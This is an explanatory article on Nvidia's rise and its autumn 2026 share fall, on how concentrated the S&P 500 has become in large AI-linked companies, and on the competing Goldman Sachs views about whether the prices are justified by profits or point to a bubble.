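# Nvidia's market value and the concentration of the US stock market in AI companies

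## How Nvidia and a few large companies came to dominate the S&P 500

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips on which most large AI models run. Until 2022 the public knew it mainly for its gaming graphics cards. The same kind of chip turned out to suit the calculations used to train AI, and Nvidia's main customers are now the companies that build and run data centers. Nvidia's market value was about $5.8 trillion in early October 2026 and fell by more than two fifths over the next six weeks.

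The S&P 500 index tracks the share prices of about 500 large US companies. Many Americans keep their retirement savings in funds that copy it, so they own a piece of Nvidia even if they never chose to. Ten companies make up about two fifths of the index's value. Investors call Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta and Tesla the Magnificent Seven.

A company's market capitalization, or market value, is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The latest trade sets the price used for every share, so a company can lose hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in a day even if only a small fraction of its shares are traded.

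A company's index weight is its share of the total market value of the companies in the index. If a company with a weight of 8% falls by 10% and the others don't change, the index falls by 0.8%. A company with a weight of 0.1% would have to lose all its value to lower the index by 0.1%. Nvidia's weight rose from about 1% at the start of 2023 to roughly 8% at its peak.

The forward price-to-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share analysts expect over the next year. At a ratio of 17, investors pay $17 for each dollar of expected annual profit. A trailing ratio uses profit the company has already reported.

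Present value is what future income is worth today, after discounting for time and risk. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 due in twelve months has a present value of $100. In theory, a share price is the present value of everything the shareholder will ever receive, so it can fall either because investors expect less profit or because they discount the same profit more heavily.

### Nvidia's market value since 2023

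| Date | Market value at the close |
|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | about $0.36 trillion |
| 13 June 2023 | first close above $1 trillion |
| 1 March 2024 | first close above $2 trillion |
| 5 June 2024 | first close above $3 trillion |
| 10 July 2025 | first close above $4 trillion |
| 29 October 2025 | first close above $5 trillion |
| 6 October 2026 | about $5.77 trillion, the record |
| 20 November 2026 | below $3.5 trillion, the low of the autumn |
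| 2 December 2026 | $3.66 trillion |
| 4 December 2026 | about $3.35 trillion (estimate) |

Nvidia took three months to add its third trillion dollars of market value and thirteen to add its fourth, a period that included the January 2025 selloff over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its value was above $5 trillion in October 2025 but ended the year at about $4.5 trillion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reports that the shares were down another 11% on 30 March 2026, as investors questioned the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI infrastructure. The shares set a new record in May, fell to a low in late July and then rose by about a quarter.

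Two announcements helped lift Nvidia's shares to their October peak, according to 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Nvidia forecast that sales would grow 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, compared with the 45% the market had expected, and it added $150 billion to its program for buying back its own shares from investors. Some accounts of the peak give a higher figure than the table because they use the highest price of the day. On the morning of 6 October the shares touched $243.37, which made the company worth $5.86 trillion, but they lost most of that gain by the close.

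Nvidia's shares had closed the previous day at $238.90, which valued the company at $5.76 trillion. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *엔비디아, 3.8%만 더 오르면 시총 6조달러 돌파*, cites CNBC's reading of option prices, which put the chance of Nvidia reaching $6 trillion at about 50% by the end of October and about 67% by 18 December.

Instead the shares fell for most of the next six weeks. They partly recovered after the low of 20 November. *英伟达市值一夜蒸发7900亿元* (卢, 2026) put Nvidia's market value at $3.66 trillion at the close of 2 December, just after a three-day rise had ended. Two days later Nvidia told regulators that it could not file its quarterly report on time, and the shares dropped 7.8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

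The dollar value for that day is an estimate. Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* that the shares were at $139.58 around noon, down 7.3%, which implies a close of about $150.60 the day before. A 7.8% fall from that close gives a price of about $138.80. With about 24.1 billion shares, the company was worth about $3.35 trillion, 42% less than at the October record.

The wider market fell much less. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, closed at 27,477 on 5 October, a record at the time. By the close on 4 December it had fallen 12% to 24,187, according to the preliminary count in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.47% that day. Other companies that depend on AI spending fell too. The software and cloud company Oracle hit its lowest price in more than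 three years, and the data center operators CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN also sank. Besides Nvidia's filing, there was bad news about OpenAI, which the Wall Street Journal had reported was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter.

### Revenue and profit over the same years

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar year 2025. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and net profit is what remains after all costs and taxes.

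| Period | Revenue | Data-center revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | about 15 | 4.4 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | about 47.5 | 29.8 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 115.2 | 72.9 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 193.7 | 120.1 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 58.3 |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 59.7 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 65.3 |

NVIDIA (2023) reported flat revenue for fiscal 2023 and a 55% drop in profit, after sales to gamers shrank by 27% and the company wrote off $1.35 billion on an acquisition it had abandoned. ChatGPT came out two months before that fiscal year ended. For fiscal 2024, NVIDIA (2024) reported more than twice the revenue and nearly seven times the profit of the year before. Nvidia's fiscal 2025 results show that data-center sales rose another 142%, to $115.2 billion.

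Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose eightfold and its net profit more than 27-fold. Profit grew faster because gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, rose from 56.9% to 71.1%, while operating expenses (research, sales and administration) only about doubled, from $11.1 billion to $23.1 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2026). Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, so it could sell eight times as much without building factories.

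Some of Nvidia's recent profit came from its stakes in other companies rather than from selling chips. When those stakes rise in value, the gain counts as profit. These gains came to $15.9 billion before tax in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia's profit for that quarter was $58.3 billion, or $45.5 billion without the gains and a few smaller items (NVIDIA, 2026). The July quarter, when revenue was $96.2 billion (NVIDIA, 2026), probably includes a smaller gain of the same kind, because net profit after tax was almost as large as operating profit before tax.

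In the October quarter, NVIDIA reported operating profit of $77.5 billion and net profit of $65.3 billion, about what one would expect after tax at the company's usual rate. Data centers brought in 93% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter that ends in January 2027, which would bring the fiscal year to roughly $424 billion, almost double the year before. However, that quarter has an extra week, and the company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

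Nvidia published the October figures in a press release on 17 November but has delayed its formal report to regulators, the 10-Q. The company disclosed a material weakness, a flaw in internal controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts might go undetected. It said that senior managers had not reported their relationships as company policy requires, during an autumn in which the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and came back. Inquisitr's summary of the notice contains nothing that puts the revenue in doubt. Still, MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) cited experts who thought that a missed deadline could bring more scrutiny of Nvidia's accounting.

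### Growth in profit or a higher price for each dollar of profit

A company's market value equals its annual profit multiplied by its price-to-earnings ratio, so a change in value comes from a change in profit, a change in the ratio, or both. This calculation uses the trailing ratio, which is based on profit from the last four quarters Nvidia had reported by each date.

| Date | Market value | Profit, last four quarters | Price-to-earnings ratio |
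|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | $0.36 trillion | $6 billion | 60 |
| End of 2025 | $4.5 trillion | $99 billion | 45 |
| 6 October 2026 | $5.77 trillion | $193 billion | 30 |
| 4 December 2026 | $3.35 trillion | $226 billion | 15 |

From the start of 2023 to the October peak, Nvidia's market value rose 16-fold while its profit rose about 32-fold, so the ratio of market value to profit halved. Profit growth therefore more than accounts for the rise in market value. If the ratio had not changed, Nvidia would have been worth twice as much at the peak.

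Nvidia's profit in 2022 was unusually low, which inflates both the growth and the starting ratio. But the result still holds when measured from the $9.75 billion that Nvidia earned in fiscal 2022, before the slump. On that basis, the ratio at the start of 2023 was 37, profit rose about 20-fold, and the ratio fell by a fifth.

Between the end of 2025 and the October 2026 peak, Nvidia's net profit over four quarters rose 94%, including gains on its stakes in other companies. Operating profit, which excludes those gains, rose 79%. Market value rose by less than 30%, so the ratio of market value to profit fell whether or not those gains are counted.

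Nvidia's forward price-to-earnings ratio was about 17 on 6 October, the day of the record, and the Bloomberg report called the valuation close to its lowest in years. At a market value of $5.77 trillion, that ratio means analysts expected Nvidia to earn about $340 billion over the following twelve months, up from $193 billion in the previous four quarters.

In the autumn fall, by contrast, market value dropped by 42% between 6 October and 4 December while trailing profit rose by 17%, because a strong quarter replaced a weaker one from the year before. The ratio of market value to trailing profit therefore halved. If analysts still expected $340 billion in profit, the forward ratio on 4 December would be about 10, which is low for a company whose sales had just doubled. Either investors no longer believed the forecasts or they had begun to discount the forecast profits much more heavily. Interest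 rates may have contributed, since investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December.

### The ten largest companies' share of the index

The top-ten share, the combined index weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, was 17% in 2015, according to *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026). By early 2024 it had risen to 33%, above the 27% usually given for the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000. It reached 36% in October 2024.

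Published figures for 2026 differ. In *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, Greenberg (2026) cited a share of about 43% in July from the investment firm RBC Wealth Management, and compared it with a normal range of 18 to 23% between 1990 and 2015. Carlson, an investment manager and markets blogger, wrote in September that the share was almost 40%.

Several things could explain a gap as wide as three points over two months. Prices moved in between. Alphabet also has two classes of shares in the index, so a list of the ten largest stocks can include it twice, while a list of the ten largest companies counts it once and has room for another large company. At October's prices, a company worth $1 trillion made up about 1.4% of the index.

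Weights also depend on which shares are counted. S&P counts only the free float, the shares that the public can trade, and leaves out large blocks that founders or governments hold, so adding up full market values gives different weights. The difference can be large. Greenberg's article quotes the investment manager Erik Kratz on the rocket company SpaceX, which joined another index, the Nasdaq-100, in June 2026. SpaceX was worth about $2 trillion, but only about $85 billion of that was free to trade. Its initial weight was about 1.3%, even after the index's rules had scaled it up, compared with the 3 to 4% that a company of its size would otherwise have had.

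Even the lower figure is far above the peak of 2000, so the broad conclusion holds. US market concentration is not extreme by international standards. Carlson reproduces a JPMorgan comparison in which only Japan and India have less concentrated markets than the United States. In South Korea, the top ten companies make up around 80% of the market, and two companies account for almost half.

The Magnificent Seven's share of the index rose from about 20% at the end of 2022 to 28% a year later and roughly a third by the end of 2024. Greenberg puts it at 33.8% in June 2026, so their share had hardly grown in eighteen months. If the top-ten figures are even roughly comparable with one another, most of the increase in the top ten's share since late 2024 came from large companies outside the seven.

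These percentages date from before the autumn fall, which must have lowered them somewhat. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index in early October and only its stock price changed, a 42% loss would cut its weight to about 5%. The top ten's share of the index would drop about two points, from 40% to 38% or from 43% to 41%. The real change depends on how the other nine stocks moved.

### Large companies and AI companies

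Ten companies make up two fifths of the index, but not all of their business is AI. Almost all of Nvidia's is, since nearly all of its revenue comes from data centers. Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for large technology companies, also earns much of its money from the AI boom, but it has a big software business as well.

Most of the other giants make their money mainly from businesses other than AI. Apple sells phones and Tesla sells cars. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, which AI helps them target. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, a growing part of it for AI, but Microsoft also sells office software and Amazon is also a retailer. Carlson counted twelve American companies worth $1 trillion or more in September, including the drug maker Eli Lilly and Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate of insurers, railroads and utilities.

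Several of these companies are also Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's data-center business took in $107.6 billion in the October quarter, of which $60.1 billion came from public cloud companies and the largest consumer internet companies, a category Nvidia calls hyperscale. Much of what Microsoft or Meta spends on AI therefore becomes Nvidia's revenue. If that spending stopped, Nvidia would lose sales at once. Its customers would at first have more cash, but their share prices would probably also fall by whatever amount investors had added for future AI profits.

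The large companies' shares do not always move together. On 2 December, when Nvidia fell 3% and Alphabet 2.8%, Meta slipped 0.3%, Apple and Tesla barely moved, Amazon ended flat and Microsoft rose slightly. That is a single day, but Nvidia's 42% fall alongside a 12% fall in the Nasdaq Composite also suggests that the shares can move differently.

Some investors think the index's exposure to AI is larger than the list of names suggests. Cyrus Amini, a wealth manager whom Greenberg interviewed, counts Tesla as part of the same AI-heavy "behemoth" and sees SpaceX, a likely future member of the S&P 500, as entangled with the large cloud companies. Tesla's share price does rest partly on hopes for self-driving cars and robots, so counting it as an AI company fits what investors are paying for, though not where its revenue comes from today. The AI share of the index depends on which companies are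 counted. Nvidia alone was roughly 8% in early October, and the total reaches two fifths only if it includes every giant with a stake in AI and a few with hardly any.

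## The case that profits justify the prices

Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, has argued since 2023 that AI stocks became more valuable because the companies became more profitable. Nvidia fits the argument well, since its profit grew faster than its market value up to the October 2026 peak. Oppenheimer makes the same claim about the big technology companies as a group.

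Axios' *Goldman Sachs says we're not in an AI bubble (yet)* quotes his definition of a bubble, which forms when the combined value of the companies behind an innovation exceeds the cash they are likely to generate. He does not treat a rapid rise in prices as proof of a bubble, and by his definition high prices are fair if high profits follow.

### Oppenheimer's argument from 2023 to 2026

By the end of August 2023, the early winners from AI had returned roughly 60% in eight months. The seven leading companies had an average price-to-earnings ratio of 25, according to Goldman Sachs (2023), compared with 52 for the largest companies at the peak of the dot-com boom and above 34 for the leaders of the "Nifty Fifty", a group of popular large stocks in the late 1960s. Technology companies' earnings per share had risen about 400% from their peak before the 2008 financial crisis, while those of all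 other sectors together had risen 25% (Oppenheimer, Goldman Sachs, 2024).

Oppenheimer also contrasted the AI boom with the late 1990s, when hundreds of speculative companies sold shares to the public to pay for their expansion. The AI boom's leaders already dominated software and cloud computing, and they paid for most of their investment from their own cash flow, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (2025). Bad investments made with a company's own cash reduce its shareholders' returns, but they are less likely than debt-funded ones to bankrupt the company and leave its lenders unpaid. Oppenheimer therefore thought a fall in technology shares was unlikely to grow into a wider financial crisis.

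He conceded in the same October 2025 analysis that signs of excess were appearing. Shares in newly listed US companies were gaining an average of 30% on their first day of trading, the most since the late 1990s. Takeovers were accelerating, and big technology companies were issuing more bonds. He named disappointing profits as the biggest risk.

In his 2024 research, he gave a more basic warning that AI's enormous spending on data centers could lower the return on each dollar invested. Software companies had earned high margins partly because they needed little equipment. Competition could lower returns further. Telecom companies built much of the internet's infrastructure in the 1990s, but competition then sharply reduced the price of broadband, and the companies that gained the most were ones that used the network without paying to build it.

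The claim about cash flow has weakened most since then. Goldman Sachs charts showed that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend $539 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, about 75% of their cash flow from operations. By July 2026, spending plans for the year were nearly 50% above the estimates of six months earlier, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). An increase of that size would raise spending to about 110% of the cash flow that analysts had expected. Cash flow has probably grown too, so the real figure may be lower, but the companies have much less cash to spare than they did in 2025.

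At the start of 2026, Oppenheimer wrote that a bear market (a long, deep fall in share prices) would be unusual without a recession, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global stocks are projected to return 11 percent in next 12 months* (2026). In November, after the autumn fall, he still expected shares to rise, though with larger swings. webindia123's *Global equities seen extending rally in 2027 despite sharp slowdown in earnings* (2026) reports that Goldman forecast a 16% return from the S&P 500 over twelve months. Technology stocks around the world had been at higher valuations about 80% of the time over the past 20 years.

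Goldman also expects profit growth to fall by at least half between 2026 and 2027. In the webindia123 report, its forecast for US companies falls from 36% to 11%. 金融界's *AI资本开支见顶，全球股市盈利“换挡”! 高盛给出2027年三大主线* (2026) gives Goldman forecasts of 32% and 16% for the S&P 500, so the bank seems to have published more than one estimate.

Oppenheimer's case has changed since 2023, when he defended valuations that were high by most standards but lower than in 2000. By late 2026 valuations were low even compared with recent years, and the uncertain part of his case was how long the profits would last.

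### Comparison with the dot-com era

The table compares the AI boom with the dot-com boom on five measures. Leverage means how heavily companies rely on borrowed money.

| Measure | Dot-com boom | 2023 to early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-to-earnings ratio of the largest companies | 52 | 25 | 19.7 for the hyperscalers in November; 17 for Nvidia at its October record |
| Their premium over the rest of the S&P 500 | 100% | 35% | roughly 0 to 15% (estimate) |
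| Profit margins | falling across the economy | leaders' margins nearly double those of the 1990s | rising across the economy |
| Leverage | rising sharply | leaders' cash, relative to market value, double that of the dot-com leaders | stable in July, with financing needs growing since |
| Technology investment as a share of GDP | reached its 1990s peak | below that peak | above that peak |

The premium is how much more investors pay for a dollar of profit at the ten largest companies than at the other 490 or so. The figures for 2000 and early 2024 come from Ben Snider, a Goldman Sachs strategist, who also found that the premium was 80% as recently as mid-2023.

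The 2026 figure is an estimate based on shares of profit. Carlson reproduces a JPMorgan chart in which the top ten companies account for almost 40% of the S&P 500's value and almost 40% of its earnings. The premium is zero if the two shares are equal, because investors then pay the same for a dollar of profit at the top ten as at the other companies. If the top ten's share of profit is three percentage points below their share of value, the premium is about 14%.

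By the same arithmetic, the top ten earned only about 16% of the index's profit in 2000, when they made up 27% of its value and traded at a premium of 100%, and about 27% of the profit in early 2024, when they made up 33% of the value. Between early 2024 and September 2026, their share of the index's value rose by about seven points, while their share of its profit rose by ten or more. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Oppenheimer's view.

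Cisco, which made equipment that directs internet traffic, is the usual cautionary comparison for Nvidia because it too was the main supplier to an investment boom. At the end of 1999 it was one of the three most valuable US companies, and its shares cost 97 times the profit analysts expected over the next year, according to *Stock Market Concentration* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024). From then until the end of 2013, its shareholders lost 5.6% a year including dividends, or about 55% in total. Microsoft's shares started at 65 times expected profit, and its shareholders lost 1% a year over the same period.

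When a company's shares trade at 97 times profit, as Cisco's did, shareholders can lose money even if the company does well. If Cisco's ratio had dropped to 17, its profit would have had to rise almost sixfold to keep the share price the same. Nvidia's shareholders did not face that danger in October 2026 because they were already paying only 17 times expected profit. But they were as exposed as Cisco's shareholders to a fall in orders once customers had built what they needed.

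### Four warning signs from the 1990s

Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs looked beyond share prices to the whole economy. In the July 2026 analysis they listed four developments that had pointed to a possible bubble in the late 1990s:

- investment stayed unusually high for years
- profit margins fell
- companies needed much more outside finance and took on more debt
- the current account deficit widened, which means the United States relied more on money from abroad.

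The four are connected. When companies invest heavily while their margins shrink, profits cover less of the spending and the companies have to borrow the rest, some of it from foreigners. The boom then depends on lenders' willingness to keep lending.

Wilson and Chang found that only the investment boom of the 1990s had returned. Technology investment had passed its 1990s peak as a share of GDP and had risen more steeply, although the boom was narrower and had not lasted as long. Profit margins had risen, and wages were growing more slowly than in the late 1990s. The current account deficit had shrunk, and corporate finances had held steady because profits had largely kept pace with investment.

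The absence of the three warning signs is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent of each other. Companies have needed so little outside finance because their profits are high, so a fall in margins would probably lead to more borrowing too. The investment also generates a good part of the profits, which is why Wilson and Chang see a growing risk of an earnings bubble. They warned against relying too heavily on the comparison with the 1990s, since this boom may have weaknesses that the earlier one did not. For instance, consumer spending and investment outside technology were both weaker than in the 1990s.

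By November one of the missing signs had begun to appear. Companies' growing need for finance had pushed up the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders demand, according to Goldman's outlook for 2027 (Times of Oman, *S&P 500 earnings growth projected to slow to 11% in 2027*, 2026). Interest rate cuts and money from abroad had relieved that pressure in the late 1990s, but not in 2026. Goldman still credited strong profits with keeping valuations away from the extremes of 2000.

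### What followed earlier peaks in concentration

Investors might worry that the index depends on so few companies, even if those companies' profits justify their weight in it. Snider found seven episodes in the past century in which the ten largest US stocks made up an extreme share of the market. The S&P 500 rose more often than it fell in the twelve months after concentration peaked.

Three of the peaks in concentration came in or near a crisis. The first, in 1932, came at the bottom of a severe downturn, and share prices then rose sharply. The other two, in 2009 and 2020, came as the economic outlook was improving quickly. These cases offer little evidence about 2026, when shares had been climbing for years.

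The peaks of 1964, 1973 and 2000 are closer matches, because all three came during bull markets. In 1973 and 2000, concentration and the market peaked together, and a recession began within a year. After 1964, the economy stayed healthy and share prices kept rising while the largest companies' share of the market declined, so the other companies' shares must have risen faster. The economy made the difference, and an investor could not have predicted from concentration alone whether the market would fall.

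Snider saw early 2024 as similar to the two bad cases because unemployment was low and concentration was rising along with share prices. But he noted that the largest stocks were much cheaper than in 2000 and that the rally in recent winners was weaker than before past peaks. The top-ten share then kept rising for at least two more years, which also shows how hard it is to recognize a peak in concentration as it happens.

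Seven cases are too few to establish a rule. A coin tossed seven times has an even chance of landing heads more often than tails, and shares rise in most years whatever the level of concentration. Two of the three bull-market cases, which may be the only relevant ones, ended badly.

Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, researchers at Morgan Stanley's investment arm, measured returns over whole periods of rising and falling concentration since 1950. The S&P 500 returned 23.5% a year from 1994 to 1999, when concentration was rising, and 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2013, when it was falling, compared with an average of 11.4% a year from 1950 to 2023. Carlson finds the pattern reassuring and calls concentration "a bull market phenomenon".

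The finding has little use as a forecast because nobody knows when concentration will stop rising. Mauboussin and Callahan call it a tautology to say that concentration has increased because large stocks have done well. If concentration peaked in October 2026, their results would point to years of below-average returns.

Their evidence on profits supports Oppenheimer more directly. They calculated economic profit, which is what a company earns beyond the return its investors require. If investors require 8% and the company earns 13% on $1,000 of capital, its economic profit is $50. In 2023 the ten largest US companies made up 27% of the market's value and produced 69% of its economic profit. The 69% share is so large partly because companies that earn less than investors require reduce the total.

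Mauboussin and Callahan also suggest that concentration may have been too low in the past. The top ten made up 13.6% of the US market in 2013. If investors had foreseen how well the leaders of 2023 would do, the figure would have been 18.1%. This assumes that 2023 prices were right, which is the point in dispute.

Concentration doesn't necessarily make the whole market more volatile. PWL Capital (2026), an investment firm, reports that yearly returns on the largest tenth of US stocks have had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 18.4%, compared with 36.3% for the smallest tenth. A concentrated index puts more weight on these steadier large stocks, which offsets some of the loss of diversification. But Nvidia is not one of the steadier stocks, as its fall in the autumn showed.

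### A record price on a low valuation

Nvidia's shares reached a record price on 6 October 2026 while trading at only about 17 times forecast profits, because analysts' profit forecasts had risen faster than the share price. For example, if forecast profits double and the ratio of price to forecast profits falls by a third, the price rises by a third.

Nvidia was even slightly cheaper than the index by this measure. The S&P 500 peaked at 7,818 the same day, according to *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026). Eight banks on Ro's list forecast index earnings of $400 to $434 per share in 2027, which puts the index at 18 to 19.5 times expected earnings. The comparison is rough because the banks made these forecasts in the weeks after the peak.

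Supporters of the high prices take the low ratio of share price to forecast profits as a sign that investors were not too optimistic. But the ratio also falls when investors expect profits to drop. Shares in mining companies and makers of memory chips often look cheapest just before a downturn, because profit forecasts for the next year are still high but investors already expect lower profits in the years after.

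Suppose Nvidia earns $340 billion next year, as analysts expected in October, and pays all of it to shareholders, who want a return of 10% a year. The company is worth $3.4 trillion today if profit then stays at $340 billion forever. It is worth the same if profit instead halves in the second year and grows by 5% a year after that. In both cases the forward ratio is 10, about the same as Nvidia's in early December, so the ratio alone can't show which outcome investors expect.

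The same ambiguity applies to the whole market. Ro notes that profit forecasts rose over the year while valuations fell, giving conflicting signals about the outlook. One of the forecasts he collects, from the French bank Société Générale, attributes the fall in valuations to a rise of one percentage point in the yield on ten-year US government bonds, a stronger dollar and a 50% rise in the price of oil. This explanation doesn't require any doubt about profits. Higher bond yields make investors discount future profits more heavily.

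But interest rates can't explain most of Nvidia's fall. They affect every company, and the S&P 500 lost only about 7% between 6 October and 4 December while Nvidia lost 42%. Investors must have become more worried about Nvidia in particular, whether about its future sales or its management and accounts.

Oppenheimer's argument is stronger in one respect at the lower price. In the example, a buyer who pays $3.4 trillion earns 10% a year even though Nvidia's profit halves. A buyer who paid the October price of $5.77 trillion would earn less than 8% a year.

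## The case that the market is overpriced

Oppenheimer's colleague David Kostin, then Goldman Sachs' chief US equity strategist, was much gloomier. In October 2024 he and his team forecast that the S&P 500 would return 3% a year, including dividends, over the next ten years, down from about 13% a year over the previous ten. They saw a 72% chance that the index would do worse than Treasury bonds (US government debt) and a 33% chance that it would lag inflation, according to Axios' *S&P 500's era of hot returns is over, Goldman says*. Fortune (2024) reported that they put the chance of an outright loss at 4%. A return of 3% would rank in the seventh percentile of ten-year periods since 1930, according to The Daily Upside's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Towering S&P 500 Gains, Says Goldman*.

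### How concentration entered the forecast

Kostin explained the forecast in an interview for Nathan and Grimberg's *Market Concentration* (2024). His team used a statistical model based on share valuations, company profitability, interest rates, the state of the economy and market concentration. Figures for the top-ten share go back only 45 years, so he also used a measure that covers a century. It divides the largest company's market value by that of the company at the 75th percentile, which is larger than three quarters of the others. By this measure, the market was more concentrated in late 2024 than at any time since 1932.

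Without market concentration as an input, the model gave a return of 3% to 11% a year, with a midpoint of 7%. Adding concentration lowered the range to between -1% and 7%, with a midpoint of 3%. That midpoint is 8 percentage points below the long-run average return of 11%, and concentration accounted for 4 of those points. Over ten years, $10,000 grows to about $19,700 at 7% a year and to $13,400 at 3%.

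Kostin argued that concentration should lower returns because an index that depends on a few companies swings more when one of them does badly, and investors in 2024 were not being compensated for that risk. The leading technology stocks traded at about 31 times earnings, so $100 of shares came with $3.20 of annual profit, while $100 of ten-year Treasury bonds paid about $4.40 in interest.

He also doubted that the leaders could keep growing fast enough to justify their prices. Investors expected growth of about 20% a year. Over four decades, only about 3% of S&P 500 companies had increased their revenue by at least 20% for ten years in a row, and only 0.1% had sustained operating margins above 50%. Nvidia's operating margin was 67% in the quarter to October 2026.

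Both reasons have a lot to do with high valuations, which the model already included. Kostin answered that valuation explains less than 10% of the variation in concentration over time. He expected the typical stock in the index to return 8% a year, and he advised pension funds and other untaxed investors to shift money into funds that hold equal amounts of every company.

### The critics and Goldman's later forecast

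Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, told Nathan and Grimberg that worries about concentration were "totally overblown". He argued that the market had become concentrated mainly because profits had. He gave the example of AT&T, the telephone monopoly that the US government broke up in 1984. Seven regional companies replaced one giant, so measured concentration fell overnight, but the shares became no safer to own.

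Lamont did think shares were too expensive. In Goldman Sachs' *Should investors worry about market concentration?* (2024), he said it hardly matters whether a market contains ten overpriced growth stocks or a thousand. He too expected lower returns over the next decade. Benstead's *Will US shares really return 3% a year for the next decade?* (2024) reports that Vanguard also forecast lower returns, of 3.2 to 5.2% a year for US shares, based on its models. JPMorgan expected 5.7%.

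The concentration variable is based on few historical cases, because a century contains only ten separate ten-year periods and concentration peaked in just a few of them. Kostin's measure was last that high in 1932, shortly before share prices rose sharply. Kostin conceded that his model had been too pessimistic during past periods of rapid technological change, and he named AI as the first reason he might be wrong.

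In November 2025 Oppenheimer's team forecast that US stocks would return 6.5% a year over ten years. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top analyst sees U.S. stocks underperforming the rest of the world*, reports that this consists of 6% from growth in earnings per share and 1.4% from dividends, less about 1% from falling valuations (the rounded figures add up to 6.4%). The team made no separate deduction for concentration, but said that it made the forecast more uncertain. Returns could be higher if the largest companies kept up their extraordinary profits, and would probably suffer if those companies faltered and no new "superstars" replaced them.

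Valuations have already fallen further than the team assumed they would over the whole decade. The team started from a forward price-to-earnings ratio of about 23, which would reach about 21 after falling 1% a year for ten years. By early December 2026 the ratio was roughly 17 to 18, based on the bank forecasts for 2027 that Ro collected. The index was still higher than in November 2025 because expected profits had risen more than enough to offset the lower ratio.

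### How the 2024 forecast has done so far

The S&P 500 was at about 5,865 when Kostin's team published its forecast. By 4 December 2026 it had risen 24% to about 7,270, which was 7% below its October peak. With dividends of roughly 1.3% a year, the total return was about 27%, or 12% a year.

A return of 3% a year compounds to 34% over ten years. At the October peak the index had already returned about 37%, more than the forecast for the entire decade. After the autumn fall, the index would have to return about 0.7% a year until October 2034 to match the forecast. Dividends alone would probably pay more than that, so share prices would have to end the period about 5% lower. To match the 7% forecast that leaves out concentration, the index would have to return 5.7% a year.

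Two good years don't refute a ten-year forecast, and Kostin had said that concentration doesn't help predict returns over the next year. But for the forecast to prove right, returns over the remaining years would now have to be very poor. Even if the index returned only 3.6% a year over that period, as it did from 2000 to 2013, the ten-year return would be about 5.3% a year.

One of Kostin's two reasons has also weakened. In November 2026 the hyperscalers traded at 19.7 times expected profit, or about $5.10 of expected annual profit for each $100 of shares. Bond yields had risen too, but much of the gap he objected to had closed. His doubts about growth remain untested, since the leaders' profits have so far grown faster than almost anyone expected.

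### Profits that come from the boom itself

Kostin worried about a valuation bubble, in which investors pay too much for each dollar of profit because prices have risen far ahead of profits. Wilson and Chang are concerned about an earnings bubble, in which prices are in line with current profits but those profits are temporarily inflated.

An investment boom can inflate profits because buyers and sellers account for the same purchase differently. Suppose cloud companies spend $100 billion a year on chips that last five years, and the chip designer keeps three quarters of the price as gross profit. The designer records its $75 billion profit immediately, while the cloud companies spread each year's $100 billion cost over five years as depreciation. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

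| Year | Designer's gross profit | Cloud companies' depreciation | Combined effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 20 | +55 |
| 2 | 75 | 40 | +35 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 | +15 |
| 4 | 75 | 80 | -5 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 | -25 |

Spending never falls in this example, but the boost to profit is gone by the fourth year. After that, profits depend on what customers pay for AI services. Faster spending growth delays that point, and a cut brings it forward. Nvidia and its largest customers are all in the S&P 500, so the index's earnings include the combined effect. This effect partly explains the ten largest companies' rising share of profits, which is good evidence for Oppenheimer's view.

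According to Goldman Sachs, Wilson and Chang think investors may be overestimating how well these profits will hold up beyond the next two or three years, above all at the companies that supply the AI boom. Profit forecasts for the next year or two can look strong until investment slows.

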